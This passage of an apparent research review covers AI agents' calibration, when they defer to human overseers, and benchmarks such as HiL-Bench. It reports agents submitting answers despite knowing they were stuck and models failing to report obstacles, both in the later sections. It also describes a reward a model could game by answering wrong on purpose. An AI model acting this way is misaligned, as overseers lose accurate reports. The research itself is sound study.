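| Afterwards | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

The intervals are wide because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. Most include 0.5, so those estimates may have contained no information about which attempts would succeed. But several also include values that would indicate moderately good discrimination. All three models scored slightly better before the work than afterwards, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

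Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and pointed out that it would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. After reading the finished code, the reviewer found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

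Doubt during the work was no more useful. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell whether or not the attempt succeeded, and average confidence on successes stayed within five percentage points of the average on failures. Claude's confidence fell further on the attempts that succeeded, by 46 points compared with 38. Three quarters of the way through, Claude was underconfident, predicting 17% success when the true rate was 27%. An agent that called for help whenever its confidence dropped would have interrupted people as often during successful attempts as during failed ones.

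Whether a model's estimates of its chance of success get better or worse as it works may depend on the model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of their work on software problems. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at the end than at the start at distinguishing problems they would solve from those they would not.

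### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The share of failed attempts given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, a reviewer without this instruction gave an 85% chance to a one-line change that seemed to fit the surrounding code. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another function would still leave the new field out of the output, and gave the change 25%. The code did fail. Looking for bugs raised the cost of review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

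A lower average is useful only if the estimates for bad work fall further than those for good work. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for both, 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Claude's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The instruction may therefore have helped Claude and Gemini to recognise bad code, although neither difference is statistically significant on its own.

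### Why correcting the numbers is not enough

Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT's estimates of whether its finished work had succeeded, adjusting them to match its actual results. This reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates from 0.42 to 0.01, while looking for bugs left a gap of 0.30. Shaikh's bound on the loss from inaccurate probabilities is a reason to make such corrections. But *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) notes that after recalibration, even a system that gives every case the same probability has a calibration error of zero.

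GPT succeeded on 35 of the 100 tasks, and its estimates afterwards had an AUROC of 0.58. If a designer used those estimates to decide when to defer, and split the tasks into the 50 with the higher estimates and the 50 with the lower ones, about 21 of the successes would fall in the higher half and 14 in the lower half. The corrected probabilities of success would then be about 42% and 28%, compared with 35% overall.

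With a deferral threshold of 0.95, the agent would ask about all 100 tasks. It would never ask if an error were less than about 1.4 times as bad as a question, and it would treat the two halves differently only if an error were between 1.4 and 1.7 times as bad. Using the exact estimates instead of two halves helps only a little. If the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, 95% of the corrected probabilities lie between about 23% and 48%. Although these probabilities are accurate, the agent would do just as well to always ask or never ask for almost any realistic judgment of how bad an error is compared with a question.

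The same method shows how much the database agent would gain from good discrimination. The table assumes that the agent is right about 90% of the records, that a designer has fully corrected its probabilities, and that it can only delete or ask.

| AUROC | Records it can delete without asking | Expected cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Under 1% | 5.00 |
| 0.70 | 24% | 4.62 |
| 0.85 | 54% | 3.37 |
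| 0.95 | 73% | 2.05 |

An agent with an AUROC of 0.58 might as well ask a human every time. At 0.85, it saves about a third of the cost. The agent that cannot tell when it will be wrong saves slightly more by running up to two checks.

Correcting overconfidence helps an agent that already has some ability to tell which tasks it will solve. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident after its failures and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose even though it got no better at telling which tasks it would solve. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were close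 to rational given their estimates of success, so the losses came from errors in those estimates.

### Measurements on newer models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested one model from each of six companies on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in every answer and 98% on average, but it was right 83% of the time. A rule to ask a human when confidence fell below 90%, or below any lower threshold, would never have made it ask.

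Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much better. It stated at least 90% confidence in 97 of its answers, with an average of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Only 69% of its other 26 answers were right, so its stated confidence helped identify which answers were more likely to be wrong. When Sánchez hid the evidence among irrelevant documents, 89% of Fable 5's high-confidence answers were right, though its stated confidence in them averaged 93.5%. The grading program marked some correct answers wrong because they used a different date format or abbreviation, so both models' true accuracy was probably somewhat higher.

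In October 2026, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary) measured agents' overconfidence on tasks they carry out by typing commands. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points. Two models small enough to run on a consumer device overestimated theirs by 22 to 24 points and 38 to 41 points respectively. One of these small models, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated an 88% chance of success on a task it failed in all 32 attempts.

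Models are much better calibrated on single questions. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* reported an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.07 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, though it was 0.34 for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had the smallest gap. The models Kaddour and colleagues tested had gaps of 0.37 to 0.66 when reviewing finished code, so good calibration on single questions is weak evidence of how well an agent will judge a long piece of work.

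### Confidence at the end of a task

The most favourable evidence comes from agents that search the web for hard-to-find facts. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in August 2026 on two sets of questions about such facts and one set of expert-level exam questions. The confidence that the agents stated at their last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the task, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the models' word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and combining the measures did not help.

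Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one clear change of approach, and the average was more than eight. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon does little to predict whether the final answer will be right. The agents' final confidence was 15 points above its earlier average when they were right and 6 points below it when they were wrong.

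A threshold of 90% applied halfway through would have caught 96% of the failures, but it would have flagged nearly every run. Of the flagged runs, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. Applied at the end, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged failed. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this gave more right answers than interrupting the agent midway, for the same number of steps. The agent can start again because reading web pages changes nothing. The database agent could get a similar benefit by finishing its research and then deciding whether to ask, before it deletes anything.

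On command-line tasks, where earlier actions limit later ones and the agents changed direction less often, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. The final scores are far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. This may be partly because Li and colleagues' agents had run commands and seen the results, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read the code but not change anything. The tasks and models also differed.

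Some of agents' apparent ability to tell when they will fail comes from the tendency of long runs to fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) predicted success in two text-based games using only the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's output. These predictions had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.86, compared with 0.68 and 0.72 for the stated confidence of an agent trained to estimate its success. Lin and colleagues also found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a step count. A designer should try the step count first, since it needs no extra computation.

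### Training models to state accurate probabilities

Part of the problem may come from how companies train their models. A common method gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so expressing doubt never increases the reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that a model trained this way is likely to be overconfident.

Damani and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2025, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states a confidence *q* with each answer, and its reward is

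*A* − (*q* − *A*)²,

where *A* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A model that is right 90% of the time earns an average of 0.810 if it states 0.90, 0.802 if it states 0.99 and 0.650 if it states 0.50, so it does best by being accurate about itself.

A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate probabilities, but it has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a model could therefore gain by deliberately giving wrong answers and stating almost no confidence in them. On a question the model has an even chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt would score −0.19 on average under the logarithmic penalty, while a deliberate mistake with zero confidence would score 0. Under the Brier penalty, the honest attempt would score 0.25 on average.

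*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) compared several rewards of this kind with the plain reward. On questions like those in training, all of them improved both calibration and discrimination. The paper's own version also beat Damani and colleagues' method on unfamiliar question sets. An agent deciding whether to start a task needs an estimate before it does any reasoning, which is harder to train. *CALIBER* (2026) found that such early estimates can collapse to a handful of values and never recover. An agent that applied a threshold to them would then have very little information for deciding whether to start. The paper's remedy was to train the early estimate first and add the other rewards later.

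Hathidara applied the idea to agents in October 2026. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted household tasks in a text game and stated at every step how likely it was to complete the task. Once the outcome was known, Hathidara rewarded the model for the accuracy of each estimate. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent still completed about 20% of its tasks.

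Much of this improvement came from learning that failure was common. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, when only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. But its confidence also better distinguished steps that led to success from steps that led to failure, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident 10% of early steps, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

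Hathidara then compared several attempts at the same task, so that differences in task difficulty would not affect the result. The agent was no better at telling which attempts would succeed than it had been before training. It had learned to recognise hard tasks earlier, but not to notice when an attempt was going wrong. In a second game, this ability improved somewhat in the first few steps, but the improvement faded later. An agent like this could usefully hand a hard task to a person at the start, but would be less help in deciding when to stop partway.

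### Estimates from repeated runs and internal activity

Designers can also estimate an agent's chance of success without relying on what it states, for example by running it several times and measuring how far the runs agree. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, August 2026) compared this with other methods, using five models that handled tasks such as airline bookings. Agreement among runs was often the best predictor of success, and asking the model to review its own work was usually the best of the methods that take little compute. No method was reliable for every model and task, and measures based on word probabilities were especially erratic. For one model helping telecoms customers, the AUROC was 0.23 using the probability of the agent's first action and 0.73 using the average over all its actions.

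Running a task several times to see whether the results agree takes several times as much compute, and an agent can't delete the same records more than once. To compare runs, it would need a copy of the database or a way to plan the deletion without carrying it out. In Li and colleagues' tests, agreement among eight runs was usually a slightly worse guide to whether the agent was right than the confidence it stated at the end of a single run.

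Another method uses the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing its output. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, recorded this activity each time a small programming model chose an action, and fitted a simple formula to predict success from it. In September 2026 they reported AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for three models and three kinds of task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for word probabilities. The activity therefore contained information about success that the word probabilities did not. The method adds little computation, but it needs access to the model's internals and a few hundred past runs with known outcomes. Because the study used complete runs, its results do not show how early in a run the method can predict success.

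### A second model and shared blind spots

A designer can have a different model judge the agent's work, but the judge needs to be good. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at every task and had it pick the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier of two sets of tasks, a random pick would have been a successful attempt 42% of the time, and a perfect judge's pick 85% of the time. The small models picked a successful attempt 54% to 55% of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 65% of the time. On one task where only one attempt had succeeded, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its own 32 attempts as successes.

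In a small test with 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found mixed evidence that such errors come from models favouring their own work. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own code and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini's estimates averaged 91% for GPT's code and 72% for its own. All of these estimates were too high, so having the other model judge the code would not have removed the overconfidence.

A second model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kaddour and colleagues' three models predicted, before work began, whether the attempt would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In Sánchez's test, at least four of the six companies' models were wrong on 47% of the questions that at least one got wrong. More lenient grading reduced this to 14%, so the size of the overlap is uncertain, but errors were positively correlated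 under both gradings.

Suppose the database agent consults a second model at a cost of 1. The second model approves 95% of correct deletions, and the agent believes it approves 20% of wrong ones. On those figures, approval raises the agent's probability of being right from 0.90 to 0.977, as with the check described earlier, so the agent deletes the records. But suppose half of the agent's errors come from a blind spot that both models share, such as not knowing about company accounts. The second model then approves all of those errors and 20% of the others, or 60% of wrong deletions overall. After approval, the true probability that the agent is right is only 0.934, so it should still ask a human. Deleting whenever the second model approves has an expected cost of about 7.4 per record, compared with 5 for asking a human at once.

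### New kinds of task

A correction for overconfidence fitted to one kind of task may carry over to a similar one. Suvarna and colleagues tested three models on two sets of command-line tasks, and all three lowered their predictions on the harder set, but not by enough. Qwen3.5-9B's true success rate fell from 42% on the easier set to 22% on the harder one, while its overconfidence rose from 38 to 41 points. Subtracting the 38 points measured on the easier set from its estimates on the harder set would have left them 3 points too high on average.

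Larger changes in the task are more dangerous. GPT-5-mini underestimated itself on loans and overestimated itself on toxic comments, so a correction fitted to the loan task would have made its estimates on toxic comments worse. Training for calibration carries the same risk. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each game, so that work doesn't show whether an agent that learns to predict its failures in one setting can do so in another. No estimate can help an agent detect a missing fact if its evidence contains no sign of it.

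Someone who checks the results can quickly detect an agent's overconfidence on a new kind of task. Suppose an agent believes 99% of its deletions are right, but only 90% are. In 50 deletions, it has an 89% chance of making three or more mistakes, compared with about 1% if its belief were accurate. Finding out whether the agent is more confident in its good deletions than its bad ones takes much longer, because 50 deletions would contain only about five mistakes to learn from.

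## Whether thinking longer can replace asking

An agent that correctly judges that it may be wrong can reduce some of its uncertainty alone, by thinking or searching. Sometimes, though, it needs facts that only the overseer knows, such as whether two sales teams need separate entries for the same customer. We can call the first kind of uncertainty removable and the second irremovable. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) similarly distinguishes questions that have no answer as posed from clear questions that a particular model may get wrong. More thought may help a model with a hard algebra problem, but if someone asks "When did the war end?", the model needs to know which war they mean.

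Suppose the database agent's 10% chance of being wrong consists of a 5% chance that the records belong to different customers, which the billing histories could reveal, and a 5% chance that they belong to one customer but the overseer wants to keep both. Even a perfect check of the histories could then raise the agent's probability of being right only to 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947, just below the deferral threshold of 0.95. The agent would have to ask regardless of what the check found, so it should skip the check. In general, if *r* is the probability that the agent is wrong for a reason only the overseer knows, deliberation cannot raise its probability of being right above 1 − *r*.

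An agent that confuses the two kinds of uncertainty can do worse than one that doesn't think at all. Suppose the agent's 10% doubt is entirely about what the overseer wants, and the billing histories match 95% of the time whatever the overseer wants. If the agent treats each match as evidence that it should delete the records, it will delete them after two matches, believing it is 99.5% likely to be right when the probability is still 90%. Its expected loss is about 11.5, compared with 10 for deleting the records immediately and 5 for asking.

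### Reasoning past a missing fact

Language models often make this mistake. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. In one, the model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight. The paper counts a model as abstaining if it admits that it doesn't know, points out what is missing or asks for clarification.

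Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to measure the effect of training models to reason at length. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and the drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on most. The researchers then let one of these models, s1.1, think for between 512 and 4,096 tokens before it had to answer. With more thinking, s1.1 got more of the answerable questions right, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. A second model showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

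The models' written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training is responsible, because it rewards definite, correct answers. In one family of models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, the models abstained less often after the stage that used such rewards.

These models are now old, but later studies have found the same behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six families with up to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the ordinary versions were better at abstaining. The reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on reasoning. They wrote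 at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. In a separate experiment, 83 people spent about the same time on both kinds of question and recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable without saying so in their answer.

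*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem about the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't give the initial rate. A reasoning model will typically notice the missing rate within a few sentences, assume one, work through thousands of tokens of possibilities and give an exact price. When the small model Qwen3-4B explicitly noticed that something was missing, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

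### Training models to stop at the gap

Reasoning on after further thought has stopped being useful is known as overthinking. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models to avoid it with the reward

0.5 + 0.5 × *A* − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *A* is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10. If it writes 30 more sentences and then guesses, it earns 0.125. If it writes the 30 sentences and then abstains, it earns 0.625, and if it abstains after only two more, it earns about 0.92.

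A model could also increase this reward by delaying any mention of the gap, but the trained models did not. Their average reasoning on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 591. Abstention improved by 14.7% according to the paper's abstract, or 17.5 percentage points according to its results, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. A simple length penalty shortened the reasoning further but reduced accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points. Rewarding only correctness also improved abstention but shortened the reasoning little. So the models may have learned to abstain mainly because 60% of their training questions were unanswerable, and the penalty for overthinking may mostly have saved computation.

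Li and Gu achieved a similar improvement using only the payphone problem. They gave one copy of Qwen3-4B a two-sentence instruction to abstain if a question was unanswerable, then trained another copy, without the instruction, to match the first copy's word probabilities. After ten rounds of training, the second copy's rate of correct abstention on other questions rose from 47% to 86%, compared with 75% for the instruction alone. Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored produced no improvement. The model could already detect missing information, and the training made it act on this.

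The trained model also abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. If a wrong guess and a needless abstention are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile when more than about 8% of questions lack something essential.

In two studies, giving a model more time to think did little to help it recognize when it should not act. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had to fix a software bug that did not exist. It correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the wording of the prompt made a larger difference. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric cases. Without any thinking, it gave a premature diagnosis in 24.2% of the cases that lacked enough information.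 A thinking budget of 128 tokens reduced this to 18.9%, but with 2,048 tokens the rate rose back to 23.2%. The model also held back in about 71% of the cases where it had enough information, so it was poor at telling the two kinds of cases apart.

### Gaps that appear during the work

A missing rate in a two-sentence problem is easy to see, but an agent often discovers a gap only after it has started work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, for the data company Scale AI. They hid three to five pieces of information in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database-query writing tasks, 1,131 in total.

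In 42% of the gaps, a value is missing, such as how fast a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions. In one task, the request is for statistics on schools in northern California, but the schools named are in southern California.

Specialists wrote the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks, and independent reviewers checked each task in five or six rounds. Every gap had to be realistic, affect the result and have one exact answer, which the agent couldn't find in its files, guess or work out from another gap's answer. For example, the reviewers would reject a gap that left out the number of retries, because an experienced programmer would guess three. Trinh and colleagues also tested each task on models, which had to fail at least 95% of the time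 when they couldn't ask. At least one model had to succeed about 90% of the time when it had all the answers. Thinking longer therefore can't remove the uncertainty in these tasks, and an agent that tries to reason its way through instead of asking will almost always fail.

The agent can put questions to a simulated person. A language model compares each question with the hidden gaps and supplies the missing answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise the agent receives only the words "irrelevant question". The main score, Ask-F1, combines the share of questions that are relevant (*P*) with the share of gaps that the agent asks about (*R*):

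Ask-F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has an *R* of 0.80 but a *P* of only 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is about 0.145. In the table below, an agent succeeds if at least one of three attempts solves the task.

| Task and model | Success with all information | Success when it must ask | Gaps found | Relevant questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
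| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

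All four models could do most of the tasks with full information, but they did far worse when they had to ask for it. The success rates make their judgement look worse than it was, because an agent must fill every gap to solve a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each gap, independently of the others, it will find every gap in a task with four of them only 14% of the time on a single attempt.

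### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models usually failed because they acted on a false belief. They asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had nearly four gaps. In one case, GPT-5.4 needed to find places with "stable economic conditions". It wrote a query that used a column called "economic_resilience", even though its documentation listed that column as missing from the live database.

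Gemini asked the most questions on database tasks, an average of 6.6, but many were too broad to get an answer. When it could ask a person, it usually ran a query but often the wrong one, whereas on its own it often failed by exploring the database without ever running the crucial query.

Claude explored the most, using two to five times as many tokens as any other model on database tasks, but it still often stopped before the crucial step. It was the only model that explicitly described a task as infeasible. In runs where Claude couldn't ask anyone, it recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of the failures where it pursued the wrong aim or made something up. When it could ask, the share was still 40%. Each figure comes from only 20 failures. So an agent that recognises uncertainty it can't resolve on its own may still not ask about it.

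An agent that goes ahead without asking can at least report the problem afterwards. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, more often failed in two tests to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such an omission makes a guess more harmful because the overseer has no reason to check it. Suppose a deletion of customer records has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong deletion causes a loss of 20 if someone notices within thirty days and 100 if nobody does. The expected loss is 2 if the agent reports what it assumed and the overseer reads the report and corrects any mistake in time, but 10 if the agent doesn't report it and nobody notices.

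### Teaching agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received a further reward equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding one was therefore worth 0.55, so a question was worth asking if it had more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. If the overseer is busier, the designer would need a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

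In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of the model on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested each version on 30 new tasks of each kind. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and the model also solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also brought smaller gains on the other. They conclude that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. It may instead have partly learned to expect gaps, since every task in training and testing had at least three.

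Instructions can have a large effect too. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks with commercial programming agents. Their original instructions let an agent skip a question if it believed it could find the answer in the code. When they told the agents that even an implicit answer in the code was not good enough, Claude Code's success rate rose by 22%, because it stopped reasoning that it didn't need to ask. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, responded more to being told that it must ask and would otherwise fail. Combined with the stricter rule, this instruction raised its success rate from 7% to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The same combination raised Claude Code's success rate only to 12%.

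Banning an agent from inferring answers from the code can do little harm in HiL-Bench, because the code never contains the answers. In ordinary work it often does, so an agent under the same ban would ask its overseer many questions it could have answered by reading a file.

Newer models do much better on the test. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. These are probably success rates over three attempts. Opus 4.6 scored 24% overall in the original paper, so Scale may have changed how it runs the test, and scores from the two sources are not directly comparable.

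The best score on the leaderboard has roughly doubled since Opus 4.6. This is strong evidence that the earlier failures were not a fixed limit of language models. Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the tasks, since Scale has published 200 of the 300. Progress has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3, below the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below the smaller V4 Flash.

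### What a late answer is worth

An agent that thinks first and asks later may get the right answer too late to use it. Gulati and colleagues explain this in terms of commitment. If *d* is a kind of missing information, such as the goal, and *t* is the point at which the agent receives it, they propose that

VOI*_d_*(*t*) ≤ VOI*_d_*(0) × (1 − *C_d_*(*t*)),

where VOI is the value of the information and *C* is the agent's commitment. They define *C* as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. Taken literally, this would make an answer worthless if the agent's first step depended on it, even with a hundred steps still to go. The bound makes more sense if *C* is the share of the whole job that the agent has already committed. If the database agent has merged 300 of 1,000 pairs of entries before it learns that the sales teams need both, the answer can save at most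 70% of what it would have saved at the start.

Gulati and colleagues expected an agent to commit quickly to a goal, because the goal shapes everything it does. They expected it to commit more slowly to an input, such as which file to use, because only some steps depend on the input and the agent may find the right file itself. They tested this on 84 incomplete tasks from three collections, with four models and more than 6,000 runs. On the tasks that used various software tools, supplying a missing goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. The table below shows how often agents succeeded with other combinations of task and missing information.

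| When the agent learned it | Input, software tools | Input, code repair | Goal, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 46% | 100% | 86% |
| 30% | 36% | 92% | 81% |
| 50% | 36% | 79% | 67% |
| 70% | 32% | 79% | 81% |
| 90% | 25% | 75% | 71% |
| Never | 33% | 63% | 46% |

On the tool tasks, learning the input halfway through still helped slightly, but learning it near the end was worse than never learning it. A late answer can do harm if the agent tries to patch finished work. In one of the paper's examples, agents learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they converted them. But each percentage in the first column comes from about 28 combinations of task and model, so the difference between 25% and 33% is only two or three successes.

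On the code-repair tasks, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%, about two thirds of the benefit of having it from the start. This contradicts the broader claim in the paper's abstract that any kind of answer does more harm than good after the midpoint. The late answer probably helped partly because an agent can rewrite code, whereas the bound assumes that it can't undo its actions. The third collection, of office tasks, provides little evidence about timing because agents succeeded less than 30% of the time even with full information.

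Gulati and colleagues also ran three models on the office tasks, for 100 sessions each, and let them choose when to ask. They warned the models in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 still succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, so asking more often was not enough to ensure a higher success rate.

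In the timed experiments, the researchers gave the agents the correct information in a clear sentence, without the agents having to ask. HiL-Bench's simulated person is similarly precise. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) compared a simulated user with 19 real people who were helping an agent with tasks such as scheduling drivers. After the agent produced a wrong plan, the people left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for the simulated user. The timed experiments and HiL-Bench therefore probably overestimate how much an agent would gain from asking a real person a single question.

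### Where longer thought helps

Thinking longer helps when the agent can find what it needs by itself. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested agents that had to search for the right tools to complete a series of tasks. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning effort increased the average number of tasks it completed from 3.40 to 5.00, and from 1.25 to 4.90 in a harder version. Extra reasoning reduced failed searches, so it didn't necessarily increase total computation. In the harder version, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per completed task at its lowest reasoning setting and 11,652 at its highest. Reasoning also helps an agent apply information it already has, as it did when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models how bad an error would be.

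Deliberation can also reveal what to ask. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could inspect the database. Reading a database doesn't commit the agent to anything, so an agent can explore before it asks, as long as it doesn't start building or deleting anything that depends on the answer. For the same reason, exploring first is compatible with Gulati and colleagues' advice to settle the goal within the first few actions, though the two may seem to conflict.

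The agent must then work out which missing facts matter. Zhou gave four leading models 43 planning tasks with some facts missing, and used optimisation software to find which of them would change the best plan. The models' first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts. Their questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the plan and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not. An agent could use some of its thinking time to estimate the value of information for each missing fact, then ask only about those that could change its plan.

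## Whether the person's answer is worth its price

An agent can ask a sensible question at the right moment and still gain nothing, because the overseer approves a bad plan. Suppose the overseer catches a wrong plan with probability *h* and never rejects a right one. The database agent is still 90% likely to be right about the customer records, so asking has an expected loss of

5 + 10 × (1 − *h*).

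Asking itself causes a loss of 5, and deleting the records without asking has an expected loss of 10. If the agent asks, the total expected loss is 5 when the overseer catches every mistake and 15 when the overseer approves everything. Asking is better than deleting at once only if *h* is above 0.5.

An overseer who misses most bad plans can still look reliable. Suppose 90 of every 100 plans are good and the overseer catches a fraction *h* = 0.2 of the bad ones. If they approve all 90 good plans and catch two of the ten bad ones, 92% of their answers are right, but most of that accuracy comes from agreeing with an agent that is usually right. The deferral threshold is 1 − (cost of asking / cost of error)/*h*. When the cost of asking is 5% of the cost of an error, the threshold is 0.95 for a perfect overseer, 0.90 when *h* is 0.5 and 0.75 when *h* is 0.2.

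### A dangerous command among the approval prompts

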